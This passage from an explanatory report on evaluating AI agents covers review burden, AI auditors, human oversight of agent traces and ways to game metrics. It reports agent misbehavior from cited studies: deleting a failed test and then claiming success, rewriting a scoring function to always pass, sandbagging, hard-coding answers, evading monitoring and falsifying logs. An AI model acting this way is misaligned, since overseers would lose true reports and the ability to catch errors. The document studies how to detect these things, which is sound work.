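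Ahuja's reported finding that hindsight understates the burden by a factor of about 2.7 holds only for the plain set-up (100/37.5). The factor is about 1.2 for the cited set-up. For the self-checked set-up, the burden is higher with hindsight, because a threshold chosen in hindsight has to stay within the limit, while one set in advance can exceed it. Testers should therefore report how often the limit held on new cases alongside every burden figure.

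Ahuja tested single models, mostly on artificial documents that are cleaner than real ones, and used personal judgment to set the production standard. The percentages may therefore not apply to teams of agents. The lender could repeat the procedure with its own systems, using 500 of its past applications to set a threshold and the other 500 to test it.

The answer key also needs checking. One of the answer keys in Ahuja's study was wrong, so two models lost points for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because its answers contained the same error. None of the study's automatic checks caught the error. Ahuja found it only after noticing an implausible result.

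### How false alarms add to the workload

Instead of relying on stated confidence, the lender could have an AI auditor read every trace and send only suspicious runs to people. Their workload then depends on three rates. Let $p$ be the share of runs with a real problem, $d$ the share of those that the auditor flags, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. Of $N$ runs, people have to review

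$$N\,[\,p d + (1-p) f\,]$$

and the auditor misses $Np(1-d)$ problems. False alarms outnumber real catches whenever $(1-p)f > pd$. The table shows the results for 10,000 runs, with a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and six minutes per review.

| Runs with a problem | Real catches | False alarms | Missed problems | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 200 | 125 hours |
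| 2% | 160 | 490 | 40 | 65 hours |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2 | 51 hours |

Between the last two rows, problems become 20 times rarer but review time falls by only about a fifth, because most of the flagged runs are false alarms. When 2% of runs have problems, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce reviews from 650 to 258. Raising the detection rate to 100% would find the 40 missed problems but increase reviews to 690.

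A frequency of 2% is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

The detection and false-alarm rates in the table are close to those in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Hall and Thompson had five models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, look for misbehavior in agent transcripts that people had already labeled, using a dataset from METR (2025). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, or cheating on a task's scoring. Every model caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 had changed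 the scoring function to always award a pass.

The auditors also caught around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In most of these cases, the models had followed instructions to sabotage a task, and the researchers had then removed those instructions from the models' reasoning. Sandbagging that arises without instructions may be harder or easier to detect.

A news report on the research, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. The ratio depends on how common misbehavior is. With a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that ratio corresponds to misbehavior in about 3.3% of transcripts. If misbehavior were half as common, the same auditor would raise about three false alarms for every real catch.

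Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to sort the real alarms from the false ones. If the auditor flags a share $a$ of all runs, the formula above can be solved for $p$:

$$p = \frac{a - f}{d - f}$$

For example, if the auditor flags 6.5% of runs, the estimated frequency is (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 2%. The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate when problems are rare. If the false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.7%. The lender would therefore have to measure the auditor's false-alarm rate on its own traces, by having people check a random sample of runs.

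AI auditors also have costs and limits. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on model use while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the transcripts when given METR's original prompt.

System A's rules for sending cases to review work like such an auditor. By the earlier estimate, its 300 referrals include 94 of the 100 wrong decisions and 206 of the 900 correct ones, for a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. Despite the high false-alarm rate, the rules still save the lender 70 hours of review because one decision in ten is wrong. If the agents improved until only one decision in a hundred was wrong and both rates stayed the same, the system would still refer about 235 applications, and only nine of them would contain an error.

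## How well people review agents' work as its volume grows

Suppose the lender's loan officers used to spend six minutes on each application and now spend three. System A's handoffs list the documents behind each claim, so the officers may be finding the right payslip sooner, or they may have stopped opening payslips. The time records would look the same either way, so the lender also has to measure which errors the officers catch.

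### What people miss in step-by-step traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

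| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The participants missed small errors that changed the result. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order and believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

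Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a check mark for each requirement the agent had met. Participants then judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

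| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants took longest to review answers with the specification, but they also judged answers most accurately with it. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one of them out badly.

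For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
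| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught errors about 15% faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more errors. Their accuracy was slightly higher only because they accepted two correct answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. They were also more confident with the new display when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only a little stronger.

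The check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A check mark for "income verified" in the lender's display should come from a program that compares the figure with the payslip.

Experts also miss many errors in other kinds of work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors.

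Comparing a loan decision with a payslip is probably easier than any of these tasks, but the lender's estimates of review burden assumed that officers find 90% of errors. If they found only 54%, as in the third user study, checking all 1,000 of system B's decisions would leave 46 errors instead of 10. System A would have about 49 instead of 15, so neither system would meet a 2% limit.

### A company that set out to double its output

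*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how review changed at a software company as its output grew. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the product, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

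Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Much of the review work became automated.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
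| Human approval without comments | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of reviews with comments rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level, because there were about three times as many pull requests and 21% of them got such a review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without a comment. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read a good change closely and had nothing to add.

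He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review until someone merged or closed them. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The AI-written pull requests also got about 9% more human comments, which suggests that reviewers weren't checking them less closely than the others.

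The company's overall turnaround time recovered in 2026 mainly because fewer pull requests received a commented review. Those that did were still slower than before the volume rose. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. These measures also don't cover outages or code that is hard to maintain.

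It's unclear how much of the doubling came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The remaining growth occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models, for example, or from something unrelated to AI.

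The study can't show that AI caused the decline in human review either. The whole company got automated review at about the time of the new goal, so there was no group without it to compare against. Managers could have reduced human review because they trusted the automated reviewers or because they wanted to merge more changes.

### Review rates on GitHub

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyzed 2,135 public GitHub repositories of AI software from 224 organizations. It counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had reviewed it within eight weeks. These are the rates for June 2026.

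| Pull requests | All counted equally | Weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Detected AI use | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| From very high-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The first column counts every pull request equally, so a few repositories with a huge number of them can dominate the result. The second averages the repositories' own rates, giving more weight to those with more core contributors. Suppose people review 80 of 100 AI-written pull requests in a repository with ten core contributors, and 40 of 100 in a repository with one. The rate would be 60% in the first column and 76% in the second.

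AI-written changes therefore received less review overall, but the difference seems to come from repositories with many such changes and few contributors. It isn't evidence that developers generally approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. The comparison is also imprecise because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left a trace, such as a note in the change record, so some of the changes in the first row were probably AI-written too.

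The last row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. The paper calls them "fleet operators" and describes them as using automation, but it selected them by volume alone, so we don't know how many run fleets of AI agents. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, before AI coding agents were common. In repositories that were active in every period studied, the rate was still 44% in June 2026, so most of the drop to 20% comes from other repositories.

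Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, down from 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 for changes without detected AI use and 1.4 for those with it. Part of this decline may reflect longer code instead of less careful reading, because the typical regular contributor produced nearly three times as much code over the same period.

Other GitHub data point the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer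 or as the author. The lender would have to make the same choice if the officer who starts a run also approves the loan.

### Sensible trust or loss of oversight

Following the same reviewers over time seems a better way to tell whether they are becoming careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

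Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was good, had too much to review, or approved out of habit. The researchers favor habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. This is weak evidence, since an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes. Checking less can also be sensible if errors have become rarer, as in Lijo's model of review time.

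The quality of the work before review is unknown. The number of errors that escape review depends on both that quality and the share of errors reviewers catch, so the same decline in checking could lead to very different results for the lender.

| | Before | Later, if the agents improved | Later, if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with an error before review | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Errors that officers catch | 90% | 60% | 60% |
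| Escaped errors | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |

In both later cases, officers spend less time, object less often and catch a smaller share of errors. Less checking was reasonable in one case, but in the other it quadrupled the number of errors that got past review. To know which case it is in, the lender needs experts to check a random sample of decisions thoroughly before ordinary review, and to repeat this every few months. Neither Yu and colleagues nor He and colleagues had data from checks like these.

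Workload needs a separate test, which the lender could run by randomly assigning officers long or short queues of similar applications and comparing how many errors they catch. Agarwal and colleagues predict that a higher load makes review shallower, but they based this prediction on developers' blog posts and Reddit discussions and haven't tested it.

### Measures to report with review time

**Planted errors caught.** As in Lijo's test of AI reviewers, the lender could plant errors in intake's summaries, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. It would have to stop the affected loans before any payout. Natural errors are often too rare to give a reliable detection rate. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a sample contains only two defects, so missing one lowers the rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 planted errors, missing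 one lowers it by 2.5 points.

The lender should also report how often officers object to correct decisions, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every error. It should list results for easy and hard errors in separate rows. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest.

**Decisions changed by review.** An officer can notice a problem and approve the loan anyway, as the participant did with the unofficial aquarium website. Counting changed decisions would reveal this, but not every change is an improvement. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct assessment. The lender could therefore calculate a net figure on applications with known answers:

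$$\text{net correction rate} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions corrected} - \text{correct decisions reversed}}{\text{decisions reviewed}}$$

A low rate can mean that the agents made few mistakes or that the officers missed them, so it should be reported with the agents' error rate before review.

Work can wait longer for review even as reviewers spend less time reading it. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. An officer who takes six minutes per application can review 70 in a seven-hour day. If 80 arrive each day, 200 will be waiting after 20 working days, unless the officer speeds up or skips some. The lender should record the number of cases waiting and the age of the oldest, separately for each type of review, so that routing cases around a slow queue doesn't look like an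 improvement.

**Agreement between reviewers.** To measure agreement, two officers can review some of the same applications without seeing each other's decisions. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly everything passes, because two officers who approve every application without reading it agree 100% of the time. In another of Jarmak's examples, two reviewers both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree on 90% of items but would agree on 82% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

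Low agreement between reviewers doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics used the same criteria to judge each of 40 data analyses done by AI agents. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a similar scale that corrects for chance. If loan officers disagree that much, the lender should have them discuss the disputed cases and clarify the lending rules before it asks them to spend more time on each application.

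## Reporting the metrics beside task success

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, shows what each agent cost to run as well as its accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaderboard's first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Equally accurate agents can differ widely in cost. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the *HAL* site lists two agents that both scored 9.2%, though one cost $1.74 to run and the other $111.11.

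HAL partly covers three of the four properties:

- **Trace quality.** Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks. It found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. The main ranking still shows only accuracy and cost.
- **Recovery.** A separate dashboard rates agents on consistency, predictability, robustness, safety and self-awareness. Robustness is the closest of these to recovery.
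- **Auditability.** HAL publishes complete traces, encrypted so that web scrapers can't collect the benchmark's contents. Outsiders can therefore check HAL's results, but they don't learn whether a company could audit the same agent in its own business.

The listed measures don't include human review time. HAL has also stopped adding new models while its team works on reliability, so its top entries are mostly models from 2025.

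Commercial indexes are more current. Artificial Analysis' coding agent index reports cost, token use and running time beside the score, but none of these measures trace quality, recovery, auditability or human review cost. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives single-attempt success rates with margins of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% ± 6.3. The next three entries scored between 40.8% and 41.5%, which is too close to rank them reliably.

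### Anthropic's report on 1,000 agents

Company reports on large agent teams differ in what they include. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), by Lance Martin and colleagues, describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents took 11 days, needed a researcher's direction and used three times as many output tokens.

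The report gives some information on each property, though mostly not as a metric. On trace quality, it says early attempts at the first proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state. On recovery, it says more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, but this failure rate doesn't show how often runs recovered. For auditability, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed every action.

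How much people have to review depends on what they want from the proof. A program checks each step, so people mainly have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement are right. Making the proof useful to other mathematicians takes more work. The first version had about 13 million lines of code, and Anthropic wrote that it was not yet in a form that the standard library of computer-checked mathematics would accept. The new proof is one seventh as long.

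The first team used roughly 6 billion output tokens, so the second used about 2 billion. At the price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the second team's run would cost about $80,000, not counting input tokens. It's unclear how much of the saving came from better coordination, because the second team also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the first team's work.

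### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines how much well-known papers report about their own tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the study after finding two results for the same model on the same benchmark that differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell whether the two were comparable.

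The study scored eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, which test a model's answers without tools. Each field gets 1 if the benchmark's paper and public code disclose it, 0.5 if they do so partly and 0 if they don't.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task set and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
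| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or fully identified the test environment. Some named a software image, but maintainers can change an image without changing its name.

The harness field slightly raises the agent papers' mean, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the mean. The difference in cost scores also comes partly from the scoring. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for disclosing the computation used in training, while SWE-bench got zero although its paper also gives training time. AgentBench got zero despite reporting the approximate number of model calls.

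One person did the scoring, and the audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later results on them. It is therefore weak evidence of how companies report results today, but it shows which details are easy to omit. The audit found omissions and no false statements, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that harnesses record these details automatically. They provide a template and short patches that make two open-source agents fill it in after every run.

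### A form for reporting results

The form below combines that template with the measures for the four properties.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| System | Model and harness versions, coordination rules, a fingerprint of the test environment, the date, and what happens after a refusal |
| Task success | Number of tasks and attempts, pass^k, a confidence interval, and the difference between two runs of the same system |
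| Trace quality | Violations of named rules, and how often a fixed diagnostician finds planted errors |
| Recovery | Conditional recovery rate for each type of fault, share of faults undetected, and duplicate actions |
| Auditability | Answers to the Auditability Card, and whether the log can settle each important policy |
| Review burden | Share of outputs and hours of review at a stated error limit, with errors counted on new cases |
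| Total cost | Input and output tokens, model cost at a stated price, and the cost of people's time |

How an evaluation counts refusals can greatly change its result. Claude Fable 5's safeguards refuse some requests or pass them to another model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. A buyer whose work never triggers the safeguards would want the first figure, while a buyer in biology might want the second.

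The lender could attach sample traces to the form. Zhang's file format for traces comes with a program that checks whether a trace has the right structure, but the program can't confirm that the trace is true.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a card with six questions that anyone publishing an agent system should answer. The first five correspond to their dimensions of auditability, and the sixth is what happens if the logs fail. System A's card might look like this.

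| Question | System A's answer |
|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | 98% of them, but final decisions lack the approver's name |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Retries and repeated requests, but not waits for a loan officer |
| Which policies can a program check? | Eight of ten; not the two about who approved a loan |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | A complete chain for at most 78% of actions |
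| What protects the record from changes? | A hash chain, with the latest fingerprint held by an outside party |
| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | The credit bureau can supply its list of queries; nothing replaces a missing approver's name |

The card is more useful than an average of the audit metrics because the missing approver appears in three of its answers. But the developers fill it in themselves and can easily write vague answers. Nian and colleagues suggest having software frameworks generate part of the card from their settings.

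### The two loan systems compared

To complete the comparison of systems A and B, suppose that system A's models cost $900 per 1,000 applications, system B's cost $300, and loan officers cost $60 an hour, more than in the earlier example. The lender also finds that system B approved 20 loans without a compliance report, because its runs continue when a report is missing.

| | System A | System B |
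|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions before review | 90% (88–92%) | 90% (88–92%) |
| Correct decisions repeated in a second run | 95% | 80% |
| Approvals without a compliance report | 0 | 20 |
| Recovery when intake reports a wrong income | 75% | 40% |
| Policy-relevant actions in the log | 98% | 70% |
| Can an auditor check who approved a loan? | No | Yes |
| Audit questions answered with adequate support | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
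| Time spent on review | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| Escaped errors | 15 | 10 |
| Model cost | $900 | $300 |
| Review cost | $1,800 | $6,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$2,700** | **$6,300** |

System B's models are cheaper, but the system as a whole costs $3,600 more because officers check every decision. That extra review avoids five escaped errors, or $720 per error:

$$\frac{6{,}300 - 2{,}700}{15 - 10} = 720$$

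System A is the better choice on cost if an escaped error costs the lender less than $720, and system B is better if it costs more. A $20,000 loan that the applicant can't repay would probably cost far more than $720, while wrongly refusing a small loan might cost less. The lender could therefore use system A for small loans and system B for large ones, if each system's error rate is similar for both sizes.

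The figure of $720 per avoided error is uncertain because a difference of five errors could be due to chance. If the true difference were 15, each avoided error would cost $240. If there were no difference, the extra $3,600 would prevent no errors. Time spent correcting errors matters much less, since half an hour per correction would raise the $720 only to $750.

### Weighted scores, minimum thresholds and frontiers

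A weighted average would give buyers a simple ranking, but the choice of weights can decide which system wins. Suppose the lender scores each system on recovery from a wrong income (75 for A, 40 for B) and on whether an auditor can check who approved a loan (0 for A, 100 for B). With equal weights, B wins 70 to 37.5. If recovery gets 80% of the weight, A wins 60 to 52. An average also allows good recovery to make up for approvals that can't be checked, which the lender's auditors might not accept.

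*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a separate result for each of eight dimensions, such as robustness, oversight and efficiency. If a decision requires a single score, testers have to declare and justify the weights before they see the results. An unmeasured dimension counts as "not applicable" instead of zero. This avoids penalizing a system for a missing test, but a developer could avoid a bad result by not running the test, so the lender should treat an unmeasured requirement as unmet.

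Their framework also has minimum requirements that a good average can't override. For example, if at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, it gets the lowest safety rating whatever its other results. A lender would want a much lower limit, since an agent with 19% unsafe actions would avoid that rating. Raza and colleagues haven't yet tested the framework in practice.

Thresholds suit requirements that a company can't trade away. System A would fail a threshold for identifying approvers, and the lender could fix this by adding a field to its log. But a small difference can decide whether a system passes a threshold. With a limit of 2% escaped errors, both systems pass on the measured rates. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.9% to 2.5% for system A and 0.5% to 1.8% for system B, so only B is clearly within the limit. The lender should decide beforehand whether the limit applies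 to the measured rate or to the upper end of the interval.

A cost–quality frontier doesn't require weighting cost against quality. It removes an option only if another is better on one and at least as good on the other. These are the lender's options per 1,000 applications.

| Option | Total cost | Escaped errors | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System B without review | $300 | 100 | Yes |
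| System A without review | $900 | 100 | No |
| System A with review of referred cases | $2,700 | 15 | Yes |
| System B with full review | $6,300 | 10 | Yes |
| System A with full review | $6,900 | 10 | No |

Moving from the first option to the third costs $2,400 and avoids 85 errors, which is about $28 per error avoided. So system A with partial review is cheapest overall if an error costs between $28 and $720.

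The only cost included in HAL's frontiers is that of running the agents. On such a chart, system B would look better than system A because it has the same accuracy at a third of the price. With the cost of people's time included, system A would look better for any company that reviews the work as this lender does.

The lender would do best to combine thresholds with a frontier. It can first exclude systems that break a firm requirement, then compare the rest on total cost and escaped errors. A weighted score adds little when there are only a few options.

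### How developers and agents can game the metrics

Agents can raise their task success scores without doing the task. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes an agent that had to reproduce a paper's results, failed to process a file, and then answered with a hard-coded value. Reading the logs can expose such shortcuts, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that an evaluation isn't credible without log analysis.

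**Padded logs.** Like the policy decidability rate, action coverage rises when developers add trivial items. If system B's developers also count 20,000 page views, all of which the system logs, coverage rises from 70% to 94%:

$$\frac{3{,}500 + 20{,}000}{5{,}000 + 20{,}000} = 94\%$$

Padding leaves the same 1,500 actions missing. To prevent it, the lender can set the list of actions before the test and report how many of each type are missing. Padding also won't help auditors answer questions about real loans, so the test that gives them only the records is harder to game.

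Developers can raise the overall recovery rate by testing mostly faults that their system handles well. Reporting a separate rate for each type of fault prevents this. Someone other than the developers should also choose some of the faults and keep them secret until the test, or the developers may repair only the faults they expect.

A system that refers only its doubtful decisions to people can reduce review time by overstating its confidence. Suppose system A starts to report high confidence in nearly every decision and refers 50 applications instead of 300. Review time falls from 30 hours to five. If those 50 include 20 of the 100 wrong decisions and officers correct 18 of them, 82 wrong decisions remain.

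A random check of unreviewed decisions would expose the problem. The 950 unreviewed decisions contain 80 errors, so a sample of 100 would contain about eight. With the original referrals, a sample of 100 would usually contain none or one.

Agents can also falsify the evidence, as METR found in the Hugging Face incident. Software that the agents can't modify should therefore write the log, and testers should compare the log with an outside record.

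Some misleading scores come from faults in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, under HAL's automatic grading, but 95.5% under manual grading. Kapoor and colleagues also had to exclude a customer-service agent after they analyzed logs and found that test data had leaked into it.

AI models can help find such faults, though unevenly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had models look for errors in a biology benchmark. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 45.8% of the known errors without summaries of what agents had done and 66.7% with them. Some other models didn't improve with the summaries or did slightly worse.

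### What a full evaluation costs

HAL's first runs cost about $1.84 each on average, but long runs or runs with many agents can cost far more. Repeating Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof 20 times to estimate pass^20 would cost about $1.6 million in output tokens alone. For runs of that size, developers can more realistically repeat smaller parts of the task and report the full run as a single success.

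Examining traces can cost more than producing them. METR spent roughly $300 per transcript on the Hugging Face investigation, although part of that paid for experiments. The lender's traces are far shorter and would be much cheaper to read.

For the lender, most of the cost would be people's time. The following estimate assumes that experts need 15 minutes to determine the correct decision on each past application and auditors need six minutes per question.

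| Work for both systems | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1,000 applications five times | 10,000 runs | $6,000 |
| Run 200 applications with five faults and once without | 2,400 runs | $1,440 |
| Settle the correct decisions | 250 hours | $15,000 |
| Review the systems' decisions | 130 hours | $7,800 |
| Answer 200 questions from the logs | 20 hours | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | **$31,440** |

People's time makes up about three quarters of the total cost. The savings from running the cheaper system would cover the total after about 8,700 applications. A lender that handles 500 applications a year shouldn't pay for all of this just to choose the cheaper system, though it may still need parts of it to prevent serious errors.

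The lender can save money by starting with the cheapest tests, such as reconstructing a few past loans from the logs, and by reading some traces from a small trial before paying for thousands of runs. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leaked test data only after they had spent a significant amount on the affected runs.
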